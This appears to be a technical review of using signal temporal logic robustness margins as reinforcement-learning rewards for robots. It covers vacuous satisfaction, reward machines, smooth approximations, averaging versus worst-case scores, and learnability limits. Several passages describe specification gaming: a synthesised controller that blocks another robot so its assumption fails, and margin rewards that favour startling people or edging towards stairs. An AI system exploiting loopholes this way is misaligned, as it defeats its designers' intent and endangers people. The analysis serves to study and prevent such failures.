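The docking formula requires 0.5 m of clearance regardless of how quickly the robot can brake. A robot moving at 1 m/s that can decelerate at 2 m/s² stops in 0.25 m. On a wet floor, where it can decelerate at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1 m. A run that passes everyone at 0.6 m has the same margin on both floors, but on the wet floor the robot could not stop in time if a person stepped into its path.

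Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules for cars with a mathematical proof of safety, has the same problem. Its rules include a minimum following distance. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the proof depends on the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the environment, and that safety cannot be guaranteed in some situations. Changes in these conditions during hard braking are especially difficult.

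Adding the assumption to the formula as a remedy, as in "if people always move at 1.5 m/s or less, then always keep 0.5 m away", creates a new way to satisfy it vacuously. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) notes that, for formulas of this type, the controller is under no restrictions once the environment violates the assumptions. If a child runs past at 3 m/s, the assumption has a margin of −1.5. Negating the assumption reverses the sign, so the whole formula has a margin of at least 1.5 even if the robot hits the child. Training on this margin would therefore reward a policy for startling people into running.

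In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) used slugs, a program that constructs controllers from formulas, to design a controller for a robot that must keep visiting two corners of a six-cell maze. The formula assumed that a second robot would keep visiting the other two corners. The resulting controller could move the first robot into one of the second robot's corners and keep it there forever. The second robot could then no longer visit that corner, so the assumption was false and the formula was satisfied, even though the first robot had abandoned its own task.

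### Which problems enforcement shares

Missing predicates, perception errors and failed assumptions can cause a filter to fail, just as they can a trained policy. On the landing, a filter with no predicate for stairs might steer the robot over the edge to avoid an approaching person. If its detector misses someone, the filter will not act. Errors in estimating the state are a major problem for filters generally.

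A filter can help with vacuity in training because it applies the speed limit whenever a person comes within 2 m, even if the policy has never slowed down for anyone. The robot still takes 0.6 seconds to slow from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s at 2 m/s², so it briefly violates the formula if someone steps out of a doorway 1 m away.

Training and filtering also differ in what they do with a badly written formula. A filter applies it exactly as written. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread temporal logic, warns that if users misunderstand a property they have written, "the tool will blindly apply this property". A trained policy may do the same, but it may also learn to exploit the mistake to score more easily. On the landing, a filter that requires 0.5 m would not correct a robot in the middle of the gap, while training on the margin rewards every extra centimetre towards the stairs.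 This kind of exploitation can arise even without learning, as it does with slugs, whenever a method searches over whole strategies for one that satisfies the formula. A filter that makes the smallest possible change to each action leaves less opportunity for it.

A faulty clause can do more harm in a filter than in training. Training may include other rewards, such as a penalty for falling, that outweigh the clause, whereas a strict filter will override the policy to enforce it. Even a correct formula doesn't guarantee that training will produce a safe policy, since the policy can learn the wrong goal from it.

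### Checking and revising formulas

Researchers in formal methods, the field that specifies and proves properties of systems mathematically, have long known about vacuity and can detect it. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes checks for clauses that can never matter and for clauses that did not matter in a particular recorded signal. If a clause never applied while a policy ran, Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios in which the agent cannot avoid it. For the docking robot, that means closing the empty corridor. Rewarding non-vacuous success would be a mistake, because it would reward the robot for seeking people out.

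Vacuity checks show whether a clause mattered in a run, but not whether training on it caused the behaviour. Bacchiani proves that the natural test for this, weakening the clause, retraining and comparing the policies, can mislead. A policy that always satisfies the stronger formula also always satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both when the reward depends only on satisfaction. Any difference between the two trained policies may then reflect only which optimal policy each run happened to find. Vacuity checks also cannot find a missing predicate, because they examine only the clauses already in the formula.

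The usual advice is to state assumptions and test them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, argues that driving is impossible without reasonable assumptions about other road users, and that forbidding every risky situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Koopman and colleagues propose dividing road conditions into narrow sets and proving safety within each, which depends on the car correctly recognising which set it is in. Majumdar and colleagues change how controllers are built so that the robot must always leave others able to do what the formula assumes. With this change, the robot in the maze waits for the other to pass, and both keep reaching their corners.

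The most general reply is that people can read a formula, notice its flaws and fix them, which is much harder with a neural network. *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cycle in which regulators write STL rules and check recorded runs against them, designers adjust the reward and retrain, and regulators revise the rules if necessary. In a racing game, this raised the share of runs that obeyed a rule to stay on the track from 8% to 99%. This is good evidence that feedback from formulas can improve compliance, but the experiment did not test whether anyone would notice a bad rule.

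Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people STL formulas for a team in a game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to accept formulas, so they did well on valid ones and were usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. People familiar with formal methods were more accurate but also tended to be overconfident, and translating the formulas into English made no significant difference. These results are discouraging for anyone who relies on inspection alone to catch bad formulas. But most participants were not experts, and Siu and colleagues did not compare formulas with hand-written reward functions, which may be even harder to check.

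## How the robustness margin is used as a training objective

A formula can shape a policy only after its robustness margin is converted into a signal that a training algorithm can use. This is difficult because the margin is computed over a whole trajectory, while most reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed for a reward at each step that depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose that 22.5 seconds into each of two docking runs, the robot is 1.4 m from the nearest person and 1.2 m from its dock. In one run it has kept at least 0.9 m from everyone, and in the other it has already passed someone at 0.4 m. If both runs go smoothly from there, their margins are 0.4 and −0.1. An algorithm that uses only the current state must predict the same value for both. The right action can also depend on the past. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) point out in *TGPO* that in a task such as "visit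 A, then B", the policy must remember whether it has been to A.

Because the margin is the minimum over a run, a robot that has passed someone at 0.4 m cannot raise it above −0.1 afterwards, and passing five more people at 0.4 m will not lower it. For the rest of that run, the margin gives the robot no incentive to stay more than 0.4 m from people.

### Rewards at the end of a run, and longer memories

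The most direct approach is to give no reward until the run ends and then give the margin as the reward. If all runs are equally long, maximising this reward maximises the expected margin exactly. But the policy then has to learn about hundreds of actions from a single number. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object that such a reward affects every state in the run equally, whether or not that state contributed to the result.

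Meng and colleagues used a simulated point robot and ten STL tasks to measure the effects of varying the reward and the memory added to the state. This memory could include a clock and flags for progress through the task.

| Added to the state | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and flags | Final margin only | 11.7% |
| Clock and flags | Final margin, penalty for forbidden regions | 46.9% |
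| Clock and flags | Final margin, penalty, distance to next goal | 84.6% |
| Clock | Final margin, penalty, distance to next goal | 47.5% |
| Nothing | Final margin, penalty, distance to next goal | 11.4% |

A policy with good memory but only the final margin as reward did about as badly as one with a rich reward but no memory. Training on STL formulas therefore has to provide both good memory and a rich reward.

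Aksaray and colleagues (2016) supplied the memory by treating the last several states together as the current state. For example, a formula may require a robot to visit its charger at least once in every ten steps. Whether it has done so depends only on its last ten positions, so the margin over that window is a function of the extended state, and an ordinary algorithm can learn from it. The drawback is that the state space becomes much larger. A robot on a grid of 100 squares has 100 positions but 10²⁰ possible ten-step histories. A neural network can take the history as a longer input instead of storing a table, but this only partly solves the problem. When Meng and colleagues tested the method, it succeeded in 84.1% of runs with the point robot but did much worse with more complex robots and longer tasks.

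A few numbers are often enough to track a formula's value. For the docking formula, they are the smallest clearance so far, the smallest distance to the dock so far, and the time. Adalat and Belardinelli's reward monitors keep running minimums and maximums of this kind and give the formula's current value as the reward at every step.

### Scoring pieces of a trajectory

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's 2019 solution applies to formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ". It divides the run into slices and scores each step by the robustness margin of φ from that step to the end of its slice. The algorithm has to wait for a slice to finish before it can score the steps, but each score reflects what happened soon after the action.

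However, adding up these scores changes the objective. If the formula is "always keep 0.5 m away", the score at each step is the clearance margin at that step. The five readings of the docking run in the earlier example score 1.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, for a total of 5.1. Training on the sum would favour a run with margins of 3, 3, −0.1, 3 and 3, which totals 11.9 but violates the formula at the third step.

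Balakrishnan and Deshmukh compared their rewards with hand-written ones on two simulated tasks. For balancing a pole on a cart, the hand-written reward was 1 for each step within wide limits and −10 otherwise, so a policy could score well while letting the cart drift slowly. The STL formula set tighter limits and also required the cart to keep coming almost to rest. The policy trained on the formula reached longer balancing times much earlier in training. In the other task, a quadrotor had to get within 5 cm of a goal in 5 seconds without rotating too fast. Training on the formula again appeared faster, but the comparison is weak because each policy was scored on its own rescaled reward.

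### Reward machines

A reward machine, the progress tracker from the mining-robot experiment, can serve as a compact memory if the policy takes the machine's state as an extra input. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to define the events that move the machine from one state to the next. In one task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a region on the left, then to one on the right, and stay there. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 once the cart had reached the left region, and 10 in the right region.

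Some policies settled on the left and collected a reward of 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore wrote another STL formula describing a cart that stays on the left half of the track for 300 steps, and ended any episode that satisfied the formula. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some had previously stalled at around 800. STL made the unwanted behaviour easy to describe, but people still had to choose the rewards and notice the loophole.

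In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) construct the reward machine from the formula. In their worked example, a system must eventually reach a target region and, after that, return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. Each departure starts a clock. The machine marks the deadline as met if the system returns in time, and otherwise enters a rejecting state permanently. The memory needed depends on how many deadlines the machine must track, not on the length of the history.

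Bozkurt and colleagues retain some of the information in the margin by treating each predicate as if its measurement were noisy, which penalises a policy for near misses as well as violations. In their example, the target region runs from 3 to 5. At position 3.1, just inside, the machine assigns a 0.6 probability to the system being inside and splits the other 0.4 equally between carrying on as before and a new deadline. The reward falls from 0.1 to 0.08. If the system stays near the edge for too long, some of this probability reaches the rejecting state and reduces every later reward.

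They also show that any policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The condition is strict because it requires the full reward at every step, and the result applies only to the environment that produced that return.

They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, in which a position had to go above 3 and then below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. They compared it with policies trained on the margin itself, which used either a recurrent network or a history of 5, 50 or 500 steps as memory. In a harder version of the task, the position also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The margin-trained policies did much worse on this version, while those trained with the reward machine satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs.

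### Choosing the times in advance

TGPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, avoids much of the timing problem by choosing when each part of the task should happen. For example, the formula "eventually reach A and eventually reach B, both within 160 steps" becomes a sequence of ordinary goals if TGPO chooses step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The policy can then earn a reward at each step for getting closer to the next goal.

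One part of TGPO proposes the times in a plan, and a policy learns to carry out whatever plan it receives. To search for good times, TGPO changes them at random and tends to keep changes that raise the reward predicted by a network called the critic. Because the critic is unreliable early in training, the search also tries random plans and reuses successful ones. Before a run, TGPO picks the plan with the highest predicted reward.

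TGPO succeeded in 86.5% of runs with a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot. Most of the other methods scored below 10% with the four-legged robot. TGPO chose one plan per starting state, whereas the other methods had ten attempts and kept the run with the best margin. The method does not cover formulas that contain "always eventually" or "or", and Meng and colleagues tested at most five time variables.

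Its success does not answer the objection that training imposes only a soft penalty. For the point robot, reaching a subgoal adds 20 to the reward, and entering a forbidden region subtracts 3 at every step from then on. Suppose four steps remain and the robot can reach the next subgoal in time only by crossing a forbidden region. The run will violate the formula either way, but crossing adds 20 and subtracts at most 12, so on these two terms alone the robot gets more reward by entering the region.

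### Learned penalties and gradients

Another option is constrained reinforcement learning, with a limit on the average margin instead of an average cost. The algorithm then maximises

expected return + λ × (expected margin − m),

where m is the required average margin and λ is a multiplier that it adjusts during training. It raises λ while the average margin is below m and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average is above m. For example, if m is 0.2, the average margin is 0.05 and the adjustment rate is 2, λ rises by 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022) used this approach, called Lagrangian relaxation, to train under STL constraints. The policy still needs a memory, and as with any limit on an average, individual runs can violate the formula.

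A designer with a differentiable simulator does not need a reward at each step. The chain rule gives the effect of each action on later states, and therefore of each policy parameter on the final margin. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase the margin. In Meng and colleagues' tests, this worked well for a robot arm, less well for a quadrotor with complex dynamics, and not at all for a four-legged robot. They suggest that the simulator's approximate gradients did not match the four-legged robot's true dynamics, which change abruptly.

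### Masking and smooth margins

Taking the minimum also causes a problem for gradients, because only the worst instant affects the score. In the docking run, raising the 0.7 clearance margin to 1.2 leaves the score at 0.4, while raising the lowest margin from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the score by 0.1. This is masking, which Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, call shadowing. It affects clauses as well as instants. In their example of a hopping robot, the predicates for speed, height and angle start at −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90, so better balance doesn't raise the score until the robot speeds up.

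A conjunction that contains an equality can never have a positive margin, however well its other conditions are met. The conjunction's margin is the smallest of its conditions' margins, and an equality such as "braking force equals its maximum" has a margin of zero at best. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch solve this by leaving an equality out of the calculation whenever it holds.

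The usual remedy for masking is to replace the minimum of n values r₁ to rₙ with a smooth approximation called log-sum-exp:

S = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βr₁) + … + e^(−βrₙ)).

The number β controls how closely S follows the true minimum, m. Each term in the sum is at most e^(−βm), and at least one equals it, so the sum lies between e^(−βm) and n·e^(−βm). Taking logarithms gives the error bound

m − (ln n)/β ≤ S ≤ m.

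For the docking run's clearance, where m is 0.4, β = 1 gives S = −0.69, which has the wrong sign, while β = 10 gives S = 0.39. But a larger β brings masking back. The table shows what share of a small improvement at each reading reaches S.

| Clearance margin | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with β = 1 | 11% | 25% | 34% | 20% | 10% |
| Share with β = 10 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 1% | 0% |

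More readings make the choice harder. With 300 readings, β must be at least 57 to guarantee an error below 0.1 m.

For "and" and "always", S is never above the true minimum, so a positive S proves that the formula holds. The matching approximation for "or" and "eventually" can exceed the true maximum by up to (ln n)/β. Suppose the robot waits 1.2 m from its dock at all five readings. Its true docking margin is −0.2, but with β = 5 the smooth margin is −0.2 + (ln 5)/5 = 0.12, so the policy gets a positive score even though the robot never docks. Errors can add up when a formula nests several operators, and the smooth margin can have the wrong sign whenever the true margin is closer to zero than the total possible error. A designer can restore the guarantee by requiring the smooth margin to exceed the largest possible overestimate.

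Singh and Saha deliberately give up this guarantee. They replace the minimum with something close to an average, less a deduction for the gap between the largest and smallest values. With their settings, the docking run scores 0.93 for clearance. A run with clearance margins of 3, 3, −0.1, 3 and 3 scores 1.88, even though it violates the formula. They argue that a reward need not have the right sign to teach good behaviour, and their results give this some support. They compared five versions of the margin on six simulated walking, running and swimming robots, and all six travelled farthest when trained with theirs.

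| Robot | Distance with the exact minimum | Distance with Singh and Saha's version |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 |

This speed did not make the controllers less likely to meet their safety clauses, such as not falling over. Across the five robots with such clauses, controllers trained on Singh and Saha's version met them in 499 of 500 test runs, compared with 496 for the exact minimum. Training on log-sum-exp produced a hopper and a walker that never met their safety clauses. But Singh and Saha used β = 1, and their formulas cover up to 20 time steps, so the approximation could be off by about 3, far more than the height and angle margins it was meant to measure.

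### Units that let one requirement dominate

Mixed units weaken the margin's guarantee and also distort training. Suppose a vehicle must keep its acceleration within 3 m/s² in either direction, stay below a speed limit and stop before a barrier. The acceleration margin cannot exceed 3. If the vehicle is 5 m/s below the limit and 200 m from the barrier, the acceleration margin is the smallest, so the reward encourages gentler driving and does not depend on speed. The speed limit affects the reward only when the vehicle is within 3 m/s of it. If speed were expressed in km/h, the vehicle would have to be within 3 km/h. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh warn that such differences in scale can make training erratic.

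Dividing each predicate by its normal range helps, but the designer is then choosing how to weigh speed against acceleration. Qian and Mitsch make this choice explicit by rescaling parts of the margin without changing their signs. One of their functions cubes negative values to penalize violations more. A speed violation of 2 then counts as 8, but one of 0.5 counts as only 0.125. For speed limits, they therefore use the cube root for violations smaller than 1, which turns 0.5 into 0.79.

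Qian and Mitsch tested rewards derived from a formal model, written in a logic other than STL, on a simulated car with changing speed limits. Many of the trained policies complied, but some exceeded the limit when the next limit was lower. They suggest fixing this with larger penalties or a shield.

### Comparisons with yes-or-no and hand-written rewards

The experiments in this section measure how well policies learn a task from a given reward, and none of them measures safety outside the training conditions. Meng and colleagues sampled 512 starting states and Singh and Saha used 100 random seeds, but both tested only in the environments the policies were trained in. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues say their method generalises better because it did well on larger grids in a task that involves fetching a key and opening a door. On the largest grid it scored 0.98 out of 1, against 0.20 for ordinary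 training. However, they trained new policies for each grid size, so the results show that the method works on harder tasks but don't show whether a policy would work on a grid it wasn't trained on.

Adalat and Belardinelli made the broadest comparison of reward types, covering 12 simulated environments. Their graded rewards come from a logic related to STL that scores formulas from 0 to 1 and has no time limits in seconds. The table gives average task completion in six of the environments.

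| Environment | Hand-written | Yes-or-no | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

Graded rewards beat yes-or-no rewards in all 12 environments except Frozen Lake, though often narrowly. Adalat and Belardinelli note that in small grid worlds, a reward based on distance can lead a policy towards obstacles. Hand-written rewards beat graded ones in nine environments. These comparisons use averages over every episode of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as final behaviour.

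Bozkurt and colleagues isolated the effect of grading by running their reward machine with and without it. The yes-or-no version satisfied the formula about as often, but the graded version usually did so with a wider margin, which was the main benefit of grading in these tests. For a designer who cares only about satisfying the formula in the training environment, grading may therefore add little once the reward machine supplies memory and frequent rewards.

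## Why a high average margin can hide violations

A policy's margin varies from run to run, so a designer who trains on margins must combine them into a single score. Designers usually take the average, which can favour a policy that violates the formula more often.

### Four ways to score a policy

Three hypothetical policies for the docking robot can be compared on just the clearance half of its formula, which requires staying at least 0.5 m from people. Policy A passes everyone at 1.5 m in 95% of runs but passes someone at 0.3 m in the other 5%. Policy B never comes closer than 0.8 m to anyone. Policy C also keeps 0.8 m away in 96% of runs but bumps into someone in the other 4%.

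| Policy | Average margin | Runs satisfying the formula | Worst margin | Average over the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 95% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.27 | 96% | −0.5 | −0.34 |

A's average margin is 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × (−0.2) = 0.94, three times B's. Training on the expected margin would therefore favor A, although A violates the formula in one run in twenty and B never does. The extra 0.7 m that A keeps in its good runs is of little use, but it far outweighs the violations in the average.

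Training for the highest satisfaction probability would choose B, but it would also rank C above A because it ignores how bad a violation is. A stricter version counts only runs that satisfy the formula by more than a chosen margin. Wang and colleagues do this for delays by maximising the chance that a run's temporal robustness exceeds a threshold. Their other score takes the lowest margin over a range of delays within each run, but they then average it over runs, which can also hide a few bad runs.

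Maximising the worst case over all runs does not help choose between policies if a person can run into the robot under every policy, because they then all have the same worst case. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) also warns that maximising the value of the worst state can make a policy overly conservative.

The average over the worst few per cent of runs, usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is a compromise between the ordinary average and the worst case. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) note in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that it equals the ordinary average when the share is 100% and approaches the worst case as the share shrinks towards zero. The choice of share can change which policy ranks higher. B scores higher than A over the worst 5% of runs, but over the worst 10% A averages 0.4 and is ahead again.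 The two policies tie at about 8.6%.

Capping the margin is a simpler remedy. If no run can score more than M and the average is m, at most a fraction 1 − m/M of runs can be violations, because violating runs score at most zero and the average therefore cannot exceed M times the share of other runs. With a cap of 1.0, an average of 0.94 means that at most 6% of runs violate the formula. In a large hall where margins can reach 5, the same average is compatible with up to 81%. Capping also changes which policy scores higher. If margins above 0.3 count as 0.3, A scores 0.275 and B scores 0.3. Setting the cap requires a judgement about how much clearance from the hazard is useful.

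### A lane-keeping example

A choice like the one between A and B arose in a driving simulator. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares neural-network controllers that steered a car through a double left turn. The formula required the car to stay within 2.25 m of its planned path at all times. Each controller ran 1,000 times, with random starting positions and noise in the steering.

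One controller had learned to imitate an expert, and another used a barrier function, a measure of safety, learned from the expert's runs. The barrier-based controller had the higher average margin (about 0.56 m against 0.43 m) but satisfied the formula in only 86.3% of runs, compared with 97.5% for the imitator. Lindemann and colleagues recommended the imitator for this formula.

The barrier-based controller failed only at the start of the turn, while the car was still correcting its initial position. When the formula applied only after the first 10 seconds, that controller satisfied it in all 1,000 runs, and the imitator still satisfied it in 97.5%. Averaging over whole runs hid both the barrier-based controller's failures and their timing. Neither controller was trained on STL margins, so the experiment shows how the average can mislead someone choosing between policies, but not how often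 margin training produces policies whose average hides violations.

### The worst runs and distribution shift

Chow and colleagues connect the average over the worst runs to distribution shift. They prove that it equals the expected result under the most harmful change to the environment's probabilities that makes no trajectory more than a certain number of times as likely. For the worst 5% of runs, that number is 20. For policy A, the most harmful change makes the close passes 20 times as likely, raising them from 5% of runs to all of them, so the expected margin becomes −0.2, as in the table. Chow and colleagues state the result for a total cost, but the same reasoning applies to any number assigned to a run, including its margin. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a training method on this equivalence.

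Two of the other scores give the same kind of guarantee. The worst case over all runs still holds however much more likely the bad runs become. If no run becomes more than 20 times as likely, a violation rate of 1% can rise to at most 20%. The expected margin alone gives no such guarantee.

All these guarantees are narrow. None of them covers a trajectory that was impossible in training, such as a collision with a glass wall in a building unlike any the robot has seen, because twenty times zero is still zero. The twentyfold limit also applies to the probability of a whole trajectory, and small changes in probability at each step multiply. If a wet floor doubles the chance of slipping at every step, a run with ten slips can be up to 1,024 times as likely. The guarantee from the worst 5% of runs concerns the average margin after the shift, and that average can also hide violations.

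Estimating the average over the worst runs also takes far more data than estimating the ordinary average. In the lane-keeping test, 1,000 runs were only enough to place the imitator's average margin over its worst 15% of runs between −1.4 m and 2.4 m. Lindemann and colleagues dropped the measure from the rest of their comparison. By their formulas, estimating the ordinary average to within 0.1 m with 99% confidence takes about 3,200 runs, while guaranteeing that the average over the worst 5% is no more than 0.1 m below its estimate takes about 700,000. These formulas are cautious, so fewer runs may often be enough.

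Training on the worst runs has another drawback. In Chow and colleagues' method, the policy needs a number in its state to track the share of bad outcomes that still matters as the run unfolds, in addition to the memory that the formula already requires.

### Evidence in favour of the average margin

The best evidence for training on the average margin comes from experiments in which the resulting policies satisfied the formula more often than policies trained for satisfaction. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) trained a simulated robot on a small grid with noisy movements. For each of two formulas, they trained one policy to maximise the probability of satisfaction and another to maximise the expected margin, using the same number of training runs for both. They then tested each policy 500 times.

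In an easy task, the robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then briefly stay out of blue regions. Both policies succeeded in every test run, with average margins of 0.23 for the probability-trained policy and 0.26 for the margin-trained one. In a harder task, the robot had to visit both a blue and a green region in every window of 4 time units. The margin-trained policy again succeeded in every run, with an average margin of 0.11, while the probability-trained policy never succeeded and had an average margin of −0.64.

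Training on the margin can produce a policy that satisfies the formula more often than training on the probability of satisfying it, because the number of practice runs is limited. Jones and colleagues point out that training on the probability is certain to find the best policy only with infinitely many runs, and theirs had 1,200. Under a yes-or-no reward, a run that almost alternates between the two regions earns nothing, so the algorithm searches at random until it happens to succeed. If one random run in 10,000 satisfies the formula, 1,200 runs have only an 11% chance of including a success. The margin guides the search by giving partial credit for near misses. It also helps when no policy can satisfy the formula, because it is still higher for the policies that come closest, while the satisfaction probability is zero for all of them.

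*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) found a smaller difference in the same direction. On a similar task that required repeated visits, the margin-trained policy satisfied the formula in 93.6% of runs with an average margin of 0.42, compared with 73.2% and 0.08 for the probability-trained policy. On a task that required reaching a region in time, both policies succeeded in at least 99.9% of runs.

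The repeated-visits result is weaker evidence for the average margin than it seems. To give the algorithm a reward at each step, Aksaray and colleagues replaced the margin r with −e^(−50r). They argue that this leaves the best policy unchanged because the logarithm that converts it back is an increasing function. But averaging before taking the logarithm can give a different result from averaging afterward, so the two scores can rank policies differently. If A and B each took a single step, the average of e^(−50r) would be about 1,100 for A and nearly zero for B, so this reward would score B much higher. It penalizes bad outcomes much more heavily than the average margin does, which may have contributed to the good result.

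### When the two goals agree

The expected margin and the satisfaction probability rank policies in the same order in some tasks. Let p be the probability of satisfying the formula, g the average margin of satisfying runs and b the average margin of violating runs. Then

expected margin = p·g + (1 − p)·b.

If g and b are the same for every policy, and g is larger than b, the expected margin rises exactly when p does. When policies differ in g or b, the policy with the higher expected margin can have the lower p. Policy A has a higher expected margin than policy B because A's g is 1.0, while B's is 0.3.

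Jones and colleagues offer a proof that, for certain "eventually" formulas, maximizing the expected margin also maximizes the chance of success. They mainly assume that states deeper inside the target region tend to have larger margins. However, the proof varies the chance of success while treating the average margins of successful and failed runs as fixed, which the assumptions do not guarantee. For example, one route might always take a robot just inside the region, with a margin of 0.3. Another might reach the middle in 95% of runs, with a margin of 1.0, but leave the robot stuck 0.2 m outside in the rest. Both routes fit the assumptions, but the second has a higher expected margin and a lower chance of success.

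They also give a more convincing informal reason. In the easy task, a robot deep inside a region is less likely to drift out by accident, so the same behaviour improves both scores. This seems likely whenever the margin measures protection against the disturbances that cause violations. It fails when the behaviour that adds margin in ordinary runs also leads to occasional bad ones.

The experiments therefore support using the margin to find good policies, but not using the average margin to choose which one to deploy. A designer can train several policies on margins, then choose among them by their satisfaction rates and worst runs.

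### The drone experiment

*Logic-VLA*, the 2026 drone study that found a trade-off between margins and task success, also reports the worst margins. Wang and colleagues used six navigation tasks in ten simulated warehouses. They started with a policy that ignored the formula and trained it further, either by imitating runs that satisfied it, with or without the margin term, or by their preferred method.

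The preferred method began with the same imitation training, then compared pairs of runs that shared a task, a formula and similar starting conditions. In each pair, one run clearly satisfied the formula and the other clearly violated it. Training made the policy favour the satisfying run until that preference reached a fixed target, and penalised the policy if it became worse at reproducing that run. Unlike the margin term, this method gives no extra credit for satisfying the formula by a wider margin.

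Wang and colleagues tested the policies on 60 combinations of task, formula and warehouse that used formulas from training, 99 that used formulas with new numbers, such as different deadlines, and 56 that used formulas with new logical structures. They ran each combination 10 times. In the table, "margin" means imitation with the margin term at double weight.

| Formulas | Training | Runs satisfying the formula | Mean margin | Worst margin | Task success |
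|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | No formula | 41.3% | −0.35 | −9.11 | 90.5% |
| Seen | Margin | 78.8% | 2.33 | −5.79 | 45.0% |
| Seen | Preference pairs | 82.0% | 0.81 | −1.62 | 89.0% |
| New numbers | No formula | 50.0% | −0.03 | −5.80 | 93.9% |
| New numbers | Margin | 72.1% | 1.81 | −7.31 | 47.4% |
| New numbers | Preference pairs | 74.8% | 0.89 | −3.79 | 92.2% |
| New structures | No formula | 56.8% | 0.07 | −6.98 | 89.3% |
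| New structures | Margin | 81.8% | 3.34 | −3.82 | 42.0% |
| New structures | Preference pairs | 82.0% | 1.24 | −2.46 | 87.5% |

Margin training had the highest mean margin in all three tests, but preference training satisfied slightly more formulas in each, had a less severe worst run and preserved nearly all of the drone's ability to do its task. On seen formulas, the worst margin with imitation alone was −5.09, and adding the margin term did not improve it. Margins also varied much more from run to run after margin training than after preference training, with a standard deviation of 3.80 against 1.33.

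The differences in satisfaction between these two methods could be due to chance, and each worst margin comes from a single run. The loss of task success is too large and consistent to dismiss. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to margin training, which they say changes the policy's behaviour more than the formula requires. Their margin term also scored a reconstructed trajectory rather than the drone's actual flight, so this implementation may have caused some of the problem.

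The tests on new formulas suggest that one policy can follow requirements it has not seen before. They do not cover unfamiliar physical conditions, because the warehouses, tasks, dynamics and range of starting states stayed the same. Even in these familiar conditions, the preference-trained policy violated 18% to 25% of its formulas.

### What training can guarantee

In all these experiments the designer could measure the satisfaction rate only after training. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for many temporal formulas, no algorithm can guarantee in advance that the policy will be close to the best possible after enough practice. Their result concerns linear temporal logic, in which "always" and "eventually" have no time limits. To give this guarantee, an algorithm would have to find, with high probability,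 a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within some small ε of the best. The number of practice steps it needs could depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

Their counterexample is a machine with two buttons. One button leads to a goal with probability p at each press, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The formula is "eventually reach the goal", and pressing the right button for ever satisfies it with probability 1. The learner does not know which button is which. If N practice presses all do nothing, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, it can only guess, and in at least one of the two possible arrangements it will be wrong at least half the time. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it therefore needs

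N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 presses if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of presses is enough. A typical safety requirement such as "never enter the trap" has the same problem. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the amount of practice that existing algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

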